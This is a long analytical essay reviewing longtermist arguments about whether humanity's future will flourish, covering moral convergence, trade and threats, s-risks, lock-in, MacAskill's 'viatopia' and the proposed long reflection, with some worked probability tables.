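A narrow target is easy to hit if people aim at it. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people in the future would similarly work out what is good and try to bring it about.

There are some grounds for optimism. People with very different values already agree on the importance of health and wealth, and attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved over the last few centuries. Future people may also have superintelligent advisers to correct their mistakes. And they may be so rich that they soon satisfy their own wants and spend the rest of their money on moral aims.

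MacAskill and Moorhouse think these grounds are weak. People with different ultimate goals can agree that health and wealth are good because both are useful for almost any purpose. A life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many desires as possible. If moral reflection is partly a random walk, people who start with similar views will also drift apart, with the average distance between them growing in proportion to the square root of time.

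Past progress often came from oppressed groups protesting and going on strike. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Wealth does not guarantee generosity either, since billionaires today give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year. Very rich people may have limitless selfish wants, such as owning as many galaxies as possible, and superintelligent advisers can help them satisfy these as easily as unselfish ones.

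The philosophical argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people will avoid learning them, or will learn them and not care. If there are none, people have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is and which kind of mind produces it most efficiently. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* was more hopeful about people who want to do whatever turns out to be right, because they would treat each other's opinions as evidence and so tend towards the same estimate of which moral theories are likely to be true. That seems reasonable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people have this motive. Most want particular things, such as to help the poor or protect nature, and would not give up these aims because of an opposing argument.

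### When would trade be enough, and what could threats do to it?

Not everyone in society may need to agree on what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a future with most of the possible value is that some people aim at the good and trade with everyone else. Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia and 1% are total utilitarians. If they divided the galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the utilitarians would get 1% of what they wanted. But the majority could be content with the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the other galaxies, perhaps in return for help with something within the Milky Way. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted.

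This trade works because the majority wants only a limited amount. Trade can also work if one arrangement satisfies both sides, as when people who value only pleasure and people who value only wisdom create beings who are both blissful and wise. Trade helps much less if several groups each want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Ten equally powerful groups would each get about a tenth of the resources, and if only one was right about what is good, about 90% of the possible value would be lost.

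People who care about the good also need bargaining power. They may have none if a dictator or a small elite controls everything, or if the system for making collective decisions ignores minorities. But trade would be easier in some ways than it is today, because superintelligent agents could find bargains that people overlook and make contracts that nobody could break.

The ability to make binding commitments would also help people make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, the world is probably worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed.

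How much damage threats do depends on the moral view. On the fussy bounded view that counts good and bad things separately, carrying out even one threat in a tiny part of the universe could destroy half of the future's value. A total utilitarian who gave suffering and happiness equal weight would care much less about such a small amount of suffering. But total utilitarians also gain least from trade when others want all the galaxies too. Trade therefore leads to a good future most reliably if people's wants are compatible and something prevents threats.

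In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after considering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after examining them more closely.

### How much of this depends on contested ethics?

The ratio of 36 to one is not secure, because it rests on an estimate that has moved tenfold in a few years. It also depends on rejecting easygoing views, and the fussy ones have implications that many people will find just as hard to accept. If value has no ceiling, for example, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. One reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* concedes that less fussy views are "not totally doomed".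 It adds that calling a future a tiny fraction of the best makes it sound barren, when it could be far better than the present world.

Someone unsure which view is right can average the estimates. Suppose you give equal odds to a fussy view, under which flourishing is 5%, and an easygoing view, under which it is 80%. The average is 42.5%. If the chance of survival is 80%, flourishing is still the larger problem, but by a factor of about five rather than 36.

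Even this average assumes that the best future is equally valuable on both views, and MacAskill and Moorhouse show that this assumption is arbitrary. They compare a cautious plan with a bold one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of leading to a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of leading to a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

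On one of the three theories considered, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three, the cautious plan wins easily, because the badness of dystopia on that one theory outweighs everything else. Comparing the theories in pairs, using the judgements each pair shares, favours the bold plan. A third method, which gives the theories equal influence by adjusting how widely their values vary, slightly favours caution. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose between these methods. The case for flourishing is strong if you accept a fussy view, but the 10% should not be treated as a measurement.

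### Might suffering matter more than missed value?

MacAskill's model becomes less favourable to both kinds of work if some surviving civilisations would be worse than extinction. He tentatively estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. At the upper end, a future that used all its resources to produce suffering might be worth −10 on a scale where the best future is worth 1. A 1% chance of such a future would cancel out the value of all the others if they achieved 10% of the best future's value. Saving humanity would then have no expected value, and the most important task would be to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk).

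The easygoing bounded view has this problem too. If a common-sense utopia is close to the maximum possible value but there is no limit to how bad things can get, then filling the 10²² stars within reach with misery would be over 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of that would make extinction preferable, so people who adopt this view because they think survival matters most may find that it counts against survival.

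MacAskill still suspects that increasing the good is usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he is "far from certain". He expects people to miss opportunities for good much more often than they create something terrible. He also points out that s-risks are hard to reduce, and that many people who work on them have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do so. Critics say much the same about flourishing, which makes this last argument awkward for him.

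A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the future will contain vast numbers of miserable lives, except where someone creates suffering as a threat, because people whose lives are not worth living could end them. The argument also fails for beings that cannot end their lives, such as farmed animals and perhaps digital minds under an owner's control.

### Could survivors correct their mistakes later?

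Maxipok is attractive because later generations can improve on whatever they inherit, as long as humanity survives. Bostrom suggested that many "sufficiently good" civilisations would gradually approach the best path. With MacAskill's figures, though, survival would be the larger problem only if survivors had more than about a 78% chance of correcting every serious mistake, assuming that failure to do so would leave a future only a tenth as good as the best.

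People can correct mistakes only if they notice them, want to correct them and still have the power to do so. MacAskill and Assadi consider an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely. Star systems may also be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them forever.

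Lock-in may be less complete than this suggests. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that an AI with fixed values would keep collecting evidence, which could change what it did and even what its concepts meant. If so, mistakes might not last forever, but the changes wouldn't necessarily be improvements.

### Can anyone make the future flourish?

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to increase flourishing. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and it is why he claims only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. Replying to readers of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, an online summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, the summary's author also calls the work exploratory and its tractability "still unclear".

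MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a few people from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital minds. He defends these in two later essays, *Persistent Path-Dependence* and *How to Make the Future Better*. Brobin thinks the first is incomplete because *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events this century could have permanent effects, but not that anyone could predict whether those effects would be good. Without the ability to predict this, a person who changed the course of history would be as likely to make it worse as better.

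The model gives a rough standard for how tractable work on flourishing must be. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight of survival. Work on flourishing is the better choice if it can add more than an eighth of a point with the resources that would add one point to survival. That is a low bar in one sense, but it is much harder to tell whether flourishing has risen at all than to name the pathogens and weapons that threaten survival.

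Flourishing may also be harder to agree on than survival. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, which announced an online debate on the subject, Tremlett (2025) gave a sample question: does any way of improving the future have as much moral support as preventing extinction? A commenter on *Against Maxipok* expected the United States, China and Russia to struggle to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. However, one participant in the *Discussion Thread* for the 2025 debate thought that designing democratic institutions for an age of AI could be tractable enough to compete with work on preventing extinction.

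Work of that kind avoids much of the disagreement because nobody has to say what the best future is. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what it would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

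## What would a safe society need in order to choose its future well?

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) describes a "viatopia" as a society "on track for a near-best future", even if its members don't know what that future looks like. The word means "by way of this place", because MacAskill intends a viatopia as a waystation. Similarly, a teenager with no idea of a career still does well to get an education, and lost adventurers do well to climb to higher ground.

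He defines a viatopia more precisely in a footnote, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, as judged by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. On the figures he used in *Better Futures*, the world today has 8% of the value of that best future. Reaching 50% would multiply the future's expected value by more than six, so becoming a viatopia would be an existential eucatastrophe.

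A society certain to end up with a future half as good as the best would pass this test, but it would have no chance of a near-best future. MacAskill set the bar for "near-best" at 90% a month later, in an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The test also lets good prospects make up for terrible ones. Suppose a society has a 60% chance of the best future, a 10% chance of one as bad as the best is good, and a 30% chance of extinction. Its expected value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it qualifies. MacAskill suggests another definition for moral views that do not measure value on such a scale. It requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, so the same society would not qualify.

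*Why Viatopia is Important* quotes an earlier wording of his, which described a world "where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". "Can" is weaker than "on track", because a society might be able to guide itself well without ever doing so. Greaves made the same objection to measuring humanity's potential by the best policy it could follow.

### Why not aim for utopia, or just fix what is wrong?

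MacAskill uses "utopianism" to mean working out what an ideal society would be and aiming for it. He thinks its record is bad even apart from the atrocities people have committed in its name. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have confidently designed ideal societies that look dystopian to later generations, and he expects any utopia we design today to look abhorrent to wiser descendants.

Others have reacted by giving up on grand visions. Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which people find the most urgent problems and solve them one by one. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar approach "protopianism". MacAskill compares this approach to a hill-climbing algorithm, which only takes small steps upwards. It will reach the top of the nearest hill, but may never reach a higher one if the path there first goes down.

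The approaches differ most over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.

| Approach | What people aim for | What they might do about superintelligence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopianism | An ideal final society | Build AI that pursues one moral theory, and hand over control | The theory is probably wrong in ways nobody can see yet |
| Protopianism | A solution to each urgent problem | Develop AI quickly to end disease and poverty | People may accept too much risk for early gains |
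| Viatopianism | A society that can find its own way to an excellent future | Avoid permanent mistakes, even if the benefits come later | People may not agree on what such a society needs |

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to evaluate than poverty or disease, and that protopianism gives people no way to say which matters more. This seems unfair to protopians, who by his own description start with whatever is most urgent. His argument works better for dangers that would cause no immediate pain, such as a superintelligent AI whose instructions secretly favour one ruler.

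Cave (2026) defends utopianism in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, arguing that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. His utopianism is pragmatic, made cautious by the failures of the twentieth century. Cave and MacAskill both call for humility, but Cave thinks people can be humble about a utopia and still aim for one.

### Resources that are useful for almost any future

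The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or idea of a good life. They would still want what he called primary goods, which help with almost any plan. MacAskill gives health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth as examples. By analogy, he proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for.

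His provisional list has five items: plenty of material goods, advanced science and technology, enough coordination to prevent wars and similarly destructive rivalry, the means to benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. One society might want to fill the galaxy with life, while another might want to restore the earth's forests and stay at home. Both would need energy and knowledge, and both would suffer from a war and lose everything in an extinction. If they shared a solar system, each could also trade what it cares about less for what it cares about more.

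The last item is roughly Ord's existential security. Ord devotes a whole phase of his strategy to it, but it is only one of the ten items across MacAskill's two lists. It may also conflict with the item on technology, since by Bostrom's argument greater technological capability could include the power to destroy civilisation.

A more basic difficulty is that resources useful for any purpose can also be used for bad ones. A dictator who hopes to rule forever also wants wealth, advanced technology and protection from pandemics. These resources make a society powerful but don't make it likely to use its power well, so MacAskill adds a list of conditions for steering.

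### What would steering require of institutions?

MacAskill names five such conditions but says little about the institutions that would provide them.

The first requirement is to keep a wide range of futures possible. Institutions would have to make irreversible decisions harder to take than reversible ones. A parliament can pass a tax by a simple majority and repeal it after the next election, but giving away ownership of other star systems might require a much larger majority, a long delay or an expiry date.

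MacAskill's recent work is a reason for such caution. He told 80,000 Hours that all the well-specified theories of population ethics (the ethics of how many people there should be and how well off) imply that the best use of fixed resources is to find the life that yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it over and over. He finds this hard to believe, and is developing a "saturation view" on which each further copy of a similar life adds less value. A civilisation that had committed to total utilitarianism would have missed this objection. But committing to the saturation view could be worse, because it also limits how bad suffering can be. Once enough beings have suffered in one way, more of the same would hardly matter. MacAskill calls this by far the view's most unappealing aspect.

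People also need the ability and the motivation to reflect on their values. Institutions can help with ability by protecting free speech, education and access to opposing arguments. AI advisers will matter too, and a handful of people in AI companies currently decide how they behave. Wiblin suggested that many people would find it creepy if an AI tried to make them more ethical, especially if its programmers held a philosophy they disliked. MacAskill replied that he would like an AI to help someone with an ethical dilemma work out what they value, instead of telling them what they want to hear, but he thinks it would be a mistake for it to promote a doctrine such as Kantianism. Users cannot easily tell whether an AI is advising them in this way, so an institution would need to let outsiders inspect how companies shape the advice.

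Motivating people to reflect on their values is harder. MacAskill notes that few people now spend time or money on ethical reflection, and that committed believers might use future technology to alter their own minds so that they never consider another view. An institution could prevent such alterations only by limiting what people may do to themselves.

The next condition is that better arguments win over time. Decision-makers would have to publish their reasons, listen to critics who have no power over them, and reopen old questions when new evidence appears. These practices work best where someone can check the answer. A forecaster who is often wrong loses credibility, but there is no similar test for a claim about what makes a life go well.

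In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai doubts that the condition is achievable without a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. He argues that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He adds that people often use moral views to compete for status but lose status by admitting it, so they rarely discuss this part of the problem. If he is right, designing good deliberation may be about as hard as finding out what the best future is. Institutions could still pursue the weaker aim of stopping people from winning arguments by bribery, censorship or threats, which does not require judging who is right.

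Decision procedures should also help people get what they value, and no familiar procedure does this in every case. Suppose 60 people would each pay £1 to have a road through a forest, and 40 would each pay £10 to keep the forest intact. The road would win a vote, but the forest would win an auction by £400 to £60. Bids reflect how much people care, but also how rich they are. If the 60 are poor, the road may matter more to them than their bids suggest.

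One commenter on the essay suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia, provided that governments prevented monopolies and taxed activities that harm others. Ord objected that even then, economic theory shows only that markets reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, not that they maximise social welfare. One person could have everything at that point while eight billion are miserable. A society may need to redistribute wealth radically before it can reach a good outcome, and the commenter agreed that redistribution had to be part of the plan.

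Finally, these arrangements must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Superintelligence could make this much harder. With it, MacAskill warns in *How to make the future better*, an entire army could in principle be loyal to one person. His remedies include buying military AI from several suppliers and restricting the use of AI to assist coups.

### Who should hold power?

David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that the essay did not mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill gave the subject a central place in the interview, which 80,000 Hours released in April 2026. He said that the questions about viatopia mattered more than his present answers. He asked how widely a society should distribute power, and whether AIs and future generations should have any. He also asked when people should make the biggest decisions, and whether by votes, auctions or some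 other method.

MacAskill thinks power should be widely distributed, though he recognises that many people who worry about existential risk disagree. Their concern is that if any of a large number of actors could release an engineered disease or build a hostile superintelligence, it may be safer to have very few actors, or only one. MacAskill thinks this view is "not insane", but that a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral beliefs, even after reflection. The people who fight their way to absolute power are also not a random sample, and he mentions Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. A ruler without equals also hears fewer objections, and so has less reason to reconsider.

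MacAskill has also helped to design an international project to build superintelligence, which would itself concentrate power. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he argues that a coalition of democracies would be safer than the United States alone. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is one in 3,125. The true figure would be higher, because the countries would face the same pressures. MacAskill admits "a huge tension" between this project and his wish to spread power widely.

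### Where the conditions conflict

Stability conflicts with keeping options open. MacAskill's model for combining them is the convention that wrote the United States constitution in 1787. A few dozen delegates agreed on procedures that were hard to overturn but allowed later generations to debate, experiment and amend. How well this works depends on how hard the constitution is to amend. Suppose five equally powerful groups vote on each change to a constitution. Each group has a 90% chance of supporting a good change and a 10% chance of supporting a disastrous one, independently of the others.

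| Votes needed | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a disastrous change passes | Chance that at least one of 100 disastrous changes passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If a disastrous change would be permanent, a simple majority is far too weak a requirement for a society that hopes to last. Requiring unanimity protects the society but blocks four in ten good changes. Requiring four votes looks like a reasonable compromise over 100 proposals, but over 10,000, at least one disastrous change would almost certainly pass.

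A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, suggested that society should remain a viatopia permanently, because it might otherwise commit itself to a vision that seemed grand but was narrow. But some opportunities are valuable only if people eventually take them. If people leave a galaxy empty forever in case they think of a better use for it, nobody will live a good life there.

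The conflict between abundance and caution will probably arise sooner. Suppose superintelligence could prevent 30 million deaths a year, but delaying it by a year would give people time to make it safer. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, so it would be worthwhile. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million, fewer than the 30 million who would die during the delay. The break-even point is 0.375 percentage points, or much less for someone who also counts future generations.

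MacAskill criticises protopianism because it cannot rank problems, but his own list includes both abundance and very low risk without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. In the interview he came closer to a ranking, saying that avoiding a permanently bad future matters more than getting the benefits quickly, because people can make up for a delay later. That rule is sensible for civilisation as a whole, but not for people who would die before the benefits arrived.

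Tristan Katz thinks MacAskill should go further. Katz argues that if the transition to superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority is to delay it, and anyone who describes a good outcome should say plainly that the transition is best avoided for now. Another commenter replied that this depends on whether anyone can stop or slow it.

Individual freedom can also conflict with collective choice. One candidate for viatopia is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals, nobody may impose theirs on others, and everyone is free to leave. But a community could alter its children's minds so that they never want to leave. The children would still have the right to go, but they could not seriously consider using it. Protecting them would take an outside authority with the power to inspect communities and overrule parents, which is the kind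 of imposition Nozick wanted to prevent.

Trade raises a similar problem because it invites threats like the one Alice made to Bob about animals. If people paid others to give up factory farming, they might not be able to tell who really planned to open a farm and who only wanted the money. MacAskill calls such extortion his biggest worry about a world of widely distributed power and trade. A collective ban could prevent it, but the majority could use similar powers to forbid whatever a minority values most. His example is a law against a blissful state of mind that only utilitarians want to create.

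### Cotton-Barratt's alternative: good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt had described a similar target in March 2024. In *Beyond Maxipok*, he argues that humanity must get a great many decisions right to come close to the best future, and will almost certainly not do so by luck. If there were 20 such decisions, each with an even chance of going well, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in a million. A process that was right 99% of the time would raise that chance to 82%. He infers that almost all great futures come from a process that makes good decisions systematically.

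Cotton-Barratt calls the goal "good reflective governance" and describes it as a basin of attraction, a state that a system tends not to leave once it has entered. Extinction is one example. Good governance could be another, because people who decide well would take care to leave their successors at least as well equipped to decide. MacAskill has to list stability as a separate requirement, while Cotton-Barratt expects it to follow from good decisions. The table of votes suggests that he may be too hopeful, since even a process that is rarely wrong can eventually make a mistake it cannot undo.

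A civilisation could also get stuck in a basin that leads somewhere of little value. A thoughtful dictator, or an AI that wants only to make paperclips, might reflect carefully and preserve its power too. Cotton-Barratt therefore opposes committing to any particular version of good governance yet. He thinks people can usually make specific plans for less than 20 years ahead, and can rarely foresee anything beyond about a thousand years. He would try to reach the good basin between those two horizons, and until then would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action. He worries more about leaving out an essential ingredient than about including too many, because a society that reflects well can discard the ones it doesn't need.

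The companion post *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that AI could negotiate on people's behalf once it had learnt their preferences, and that a highly truthful AI could confirm that someone was keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets. It also argues for involving as many people as possible, on the grounds that a solution agreed among 100,000 people is better than one agreed among 100.

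Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill disagree mainly about whether careful thinkers would reach the same moral conclusions. Cotton-Barratt mostly believes they would, so he cares most that the process starts well. He adds that his argument doesn't require this convergence, only that we have no reason, from our present position, to prefer one adequate process to another. MacAskill is much less sure that people would converge, and puts more hope in compromise between groups who continue to disagree. Both men treat the long reflection as closely related to their ideas, and it would be one form that viatopia could take.

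### Is viatopia specific enough to be useful?

Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was "slightly vacuous", since it seems obvious that people who want to reach a good place should first reach somewhere on the way to it. MacAskill agreed that the concept is not very substantive and called it a framework for organising thought. But he said it was "not totally trivial", because utopians and protopians would make different choices about AI.

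This is a reasonable defence of the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is useful as a guide. MacAskill published his proposals against AI-assisted coups in August 2025, five months before the viatopia essay, so people can evidently reach practical recommendations without the concept. He also concedes that the concept would matter little if a near-best future were easy to reach, because society would probably get there anyway. Its importance therefore depends on the disputed argument that only a narrow range of futures would be near-best.

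Mathers asks why anyone should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. If we are equally bad at both, we gain nothing by aiming for a viatopia instead. The analogies of the teenager and the adventurers do not answer this objection. Parents have seen education help other teenagers, and walkers know from experience that high ground gives a view, but nobody has seen a civilisation reach a near-best future. We have better evidence about parts of MacAskill's list, since history shows that some constitutions outlast bad leaders and that censorship protects errors. This evidence supports the individual conditions more than the claim that together they would make an excellent future likely.

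The conditions also favour some values over others. Someone who believes God has already revealed how people should live will see little merit in keeping every option open, and someone who thinks wisdom belongs to elders may not want collective debate to decide. MacAskill can reply that such people might still prefer viatopia to a world in which their rivals win. But viatopia would then be a compromise that people have to negotiate, and some will refuse.

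Critics have also questioned MacAskill's authority to propose viatopia. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), which discusses his earlier book, accused him and his movement of acting as humanity's legislators without its consent. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a related complaint about his theory of value, citing Popper's attack on thinkers who expect an intellectual method to answer questions that people must work out for themselves. Viatopia is less vulnerable to this criticism than a utopia, because it leaves the final answer to others. Yet somebody has to choose the procedures, and deciding who may vote or own resources could settle much of the outcome. One reader of the Forethought newsletter thought it was itself utopian to expect "we" to reach a useful consensus, since most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion.

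Charbel Raphael's response is more sympathetic. He would combine all three approaches: small societies that experiment with their own ideals, a budget for solving urgent problems one by one, and viatopia as a shared culture. He expects the shared culture to be the hard part, because common values usually emerge from history rather than design. His example of success is the United Nations Charter, which brought countries into agreement without making them alike. But the Charter followed a world war, whereas MacAskill wants people to agree before they make decisions they cannot reverse.

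## Should a safe civilisation pause for a long reflection?

A society with wealth, safety and good institutions would still have to decide when to act on its values. MacAskill and Ord think it should wait. They propose a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe, would spend a long time working out what is of value before doing anything momentous that it could not undo. Ord makes this the second phase of his strategy for humanity, after reaching existential security and before achieving humanity's potential.

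The novelist Robert Heinlein imagined something similar in *Beyond This Horizon* (1942). Human Progress' *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery* retells the story of a man in a prosperous future who refuses to help the human race survive until someone can tell him why it should. An official has no answer, but asks whether the man would cooperate if people seriously tried to find one. The society later begins a "Great Research", parts of which will take far longer than a lifetime.

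### From a podcast to a grand strategy

MacAskill coined the term "long reflection" and explained it in two podcast interviews in 2018. In January he told 80,000 Hours that he imagined "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". They would already have reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero, and they would have far more intelligence and technology than we do. In September he told the AI Alignment Podcast that the period might last a million years. MichaelA (2020) collected these early discussions in *Quotes about the long reflection* and found very few others.

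The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford put the idea on its research agenda in 2019, asking whether such a period would be warranted and how people should organise it. The following year, Ord made it part of a larger strategy in *The precipice*. He returned to it in 2026, the same year that Wei Dai (2026) proposed a variant in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Estimates of its length range from centuries to a million years or more, and most of them are listed in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*.

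| Source | Suggested length |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Many centuries |
| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years |

The longest figures are based on how long humanity could wait without losing much, not on how long moral questions take to answer. MacAskill compares the decision to choosing a career, which deserves some thought because so much of one's life depends on it. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection is like spending about seven hours of an 80-year life.

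### What would have to wait?

Ord would delay bold actions that could lock in large parts of humanity's future, such as spreading through the galaxy or redesigning human biology. In his 2026 comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he adds superintelligent AI to these examples. MacAskill imagines people who have learnt to control powerful AI simply telling it to work out what is right and then do it. He thinks this would be reckless even if there are objective moral truths for the AI to find.

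Most of life would go on as usual during a long reflection. Ord compares it to the Renaissance, which lasted for centuries and involved many fields, while most people got on with other things. People could still cure diseases, start companies and change their governments. Some would have to study science, engineering, economics and politics as part of the reflection, because people would need to work out which futures are possible as well as which are best.

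Ord asks only that a safe civilisation be confident enough about the broad shape of its aims before each irreversible step. It would not need a complete theory of value before doing anything ambitious, so different projects could begin at different times. Other galaxies would take millions of years to reach, so he thinks people could reasonably spend even longer deciding whether and how to settle them.

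Ord suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, but keeping every option open would include the option of deliberate extinction, which would close all the others. He would not ban extinction forever, in case people eventually had good reason to choose it, but he would require a long delay or a large supermajority. A permanent commitment to prevent existential catastrophe would also be a form of lock-in. Ord would accept a little lock-in to avoid much more, and would make the commitment very difficult but not impossible to overturn, like a constitution.

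### Why does moral uncertainty favour waiting?

MacAskill's main reason for waiting is that we are probably making moral mistakes as serious as those of past societies. Even Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, defended slavery, arguing that some people could not have good lives without it. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that defends a faster version of the proposal, applies MacAskill's concern to space settlement. If people had been able to settle other stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and people who did so today might take factory farming.

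Even people with good intentions could do great harm if they acted on the wrong moral theory. Under total utilitarianism, a population of a trillion people with one unit of wellbeing each has a value of plus one trillion. On "critical-level" views, the value a life adds is its wellbeing minus some threshold, so if the threshold is three units, the same population has a value of minus two trillion. Philosophers do not know which view is correct, so they cannot tell whether a civilisation that filled a galaxy with such people would have created something wonderful or something much worse than an empty galaxy.

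The case for waiting doesn't depend on there being an objective answer. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible would do well to think carefully first, even if beauty is subjective. Ord, quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), hopes people will find the true answer if there is one, or else the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they would not converge, he hopes for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives".

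MacAskill also thinks the prospect of a long reflection gives people another reason to prevent extinction, whatever their present moral views. If our descendants will understand ethics better than we do, we should make sure that they exist and can decide. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, thinks people overrate this argument, especially people who might conclude that preventing suffering matters most. Careful and compassionate descendants could decide not to settle space. But if people like that are in charge, humanity has already avoided most of the worst futures. The futures with the most suffering are probably those in which nobody reflects, or in which the people who do have no power. Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value, but it gives little protection in the cases that worry him most.

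### What would waiting cost?

The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies recede too far for anyone leaving the earth ever to reach them. This might seem to be a reason to hurry. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses "about one part in five billion" of what humanity could reach. Over 10,000 years this comes to

10,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.000002, or 0.0002%.

Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. The loss looks larger in absolute terms. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, four move out of reach every year, and 40,000 would do so in 10,000 years. A total utilitarian should regard that as an immense loss, but waiting would more than make up for it if it improved the use of the remaining galaxies by even three parts in a million.

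The risk of catastrophe during the wait matters far more. If existential risk is 1% per century, the chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at 1% per century | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| At 0.1% per century | 1% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| At 0.01% per century | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
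| At one in a million per century | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Reachable universe lost | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Even if the risk of catastrophe were only one in a million per century, the expected loss from it would be 50 times the loss from receding galaxies. The two losses would be equal only if the risk were about one in 50 million per century. Over 10,000 years of waiting, natural risks alone, which Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century, would cause an expected loss about 5,000 times that from receding galaxies.

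These figures measure the loss from waiting only if going ahead would have removed the danger. Suppose that settling the stars at once would end all existential risk, but would lead to a future only 10% as good as the best. At 1% risk per century, a 10,000-year reflection would be worthwhile only if it raised that figure above 27%, because humanity would have only a 37% chance of completing it. At 0.1% per century, 11.1% would be enough. Waiting adds no risk if the same dangers would follow people to the stars, and it may make humanity safer if rushing to expand would itself be dangerous. MacAskill and Ord put security before reflection because reflecting for 10,000 years in a dangerous world would be a very bad gamble unless the alternatives were just as dangerous.

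### Does becoming safe already settle the big questions?

The philosophers assume that people can become safe first and make the irreversible choices later. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), doubts that they can. To end the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single dominant power. Whether to create one is the kind of question that a long reflection is meant to answer. MacAskill hopes that intellectually enhanced people will take part, but whether to alter human nature is another such question. If the alterations turned out to be a mistake, people whose minds had been altered would have to recognise it.

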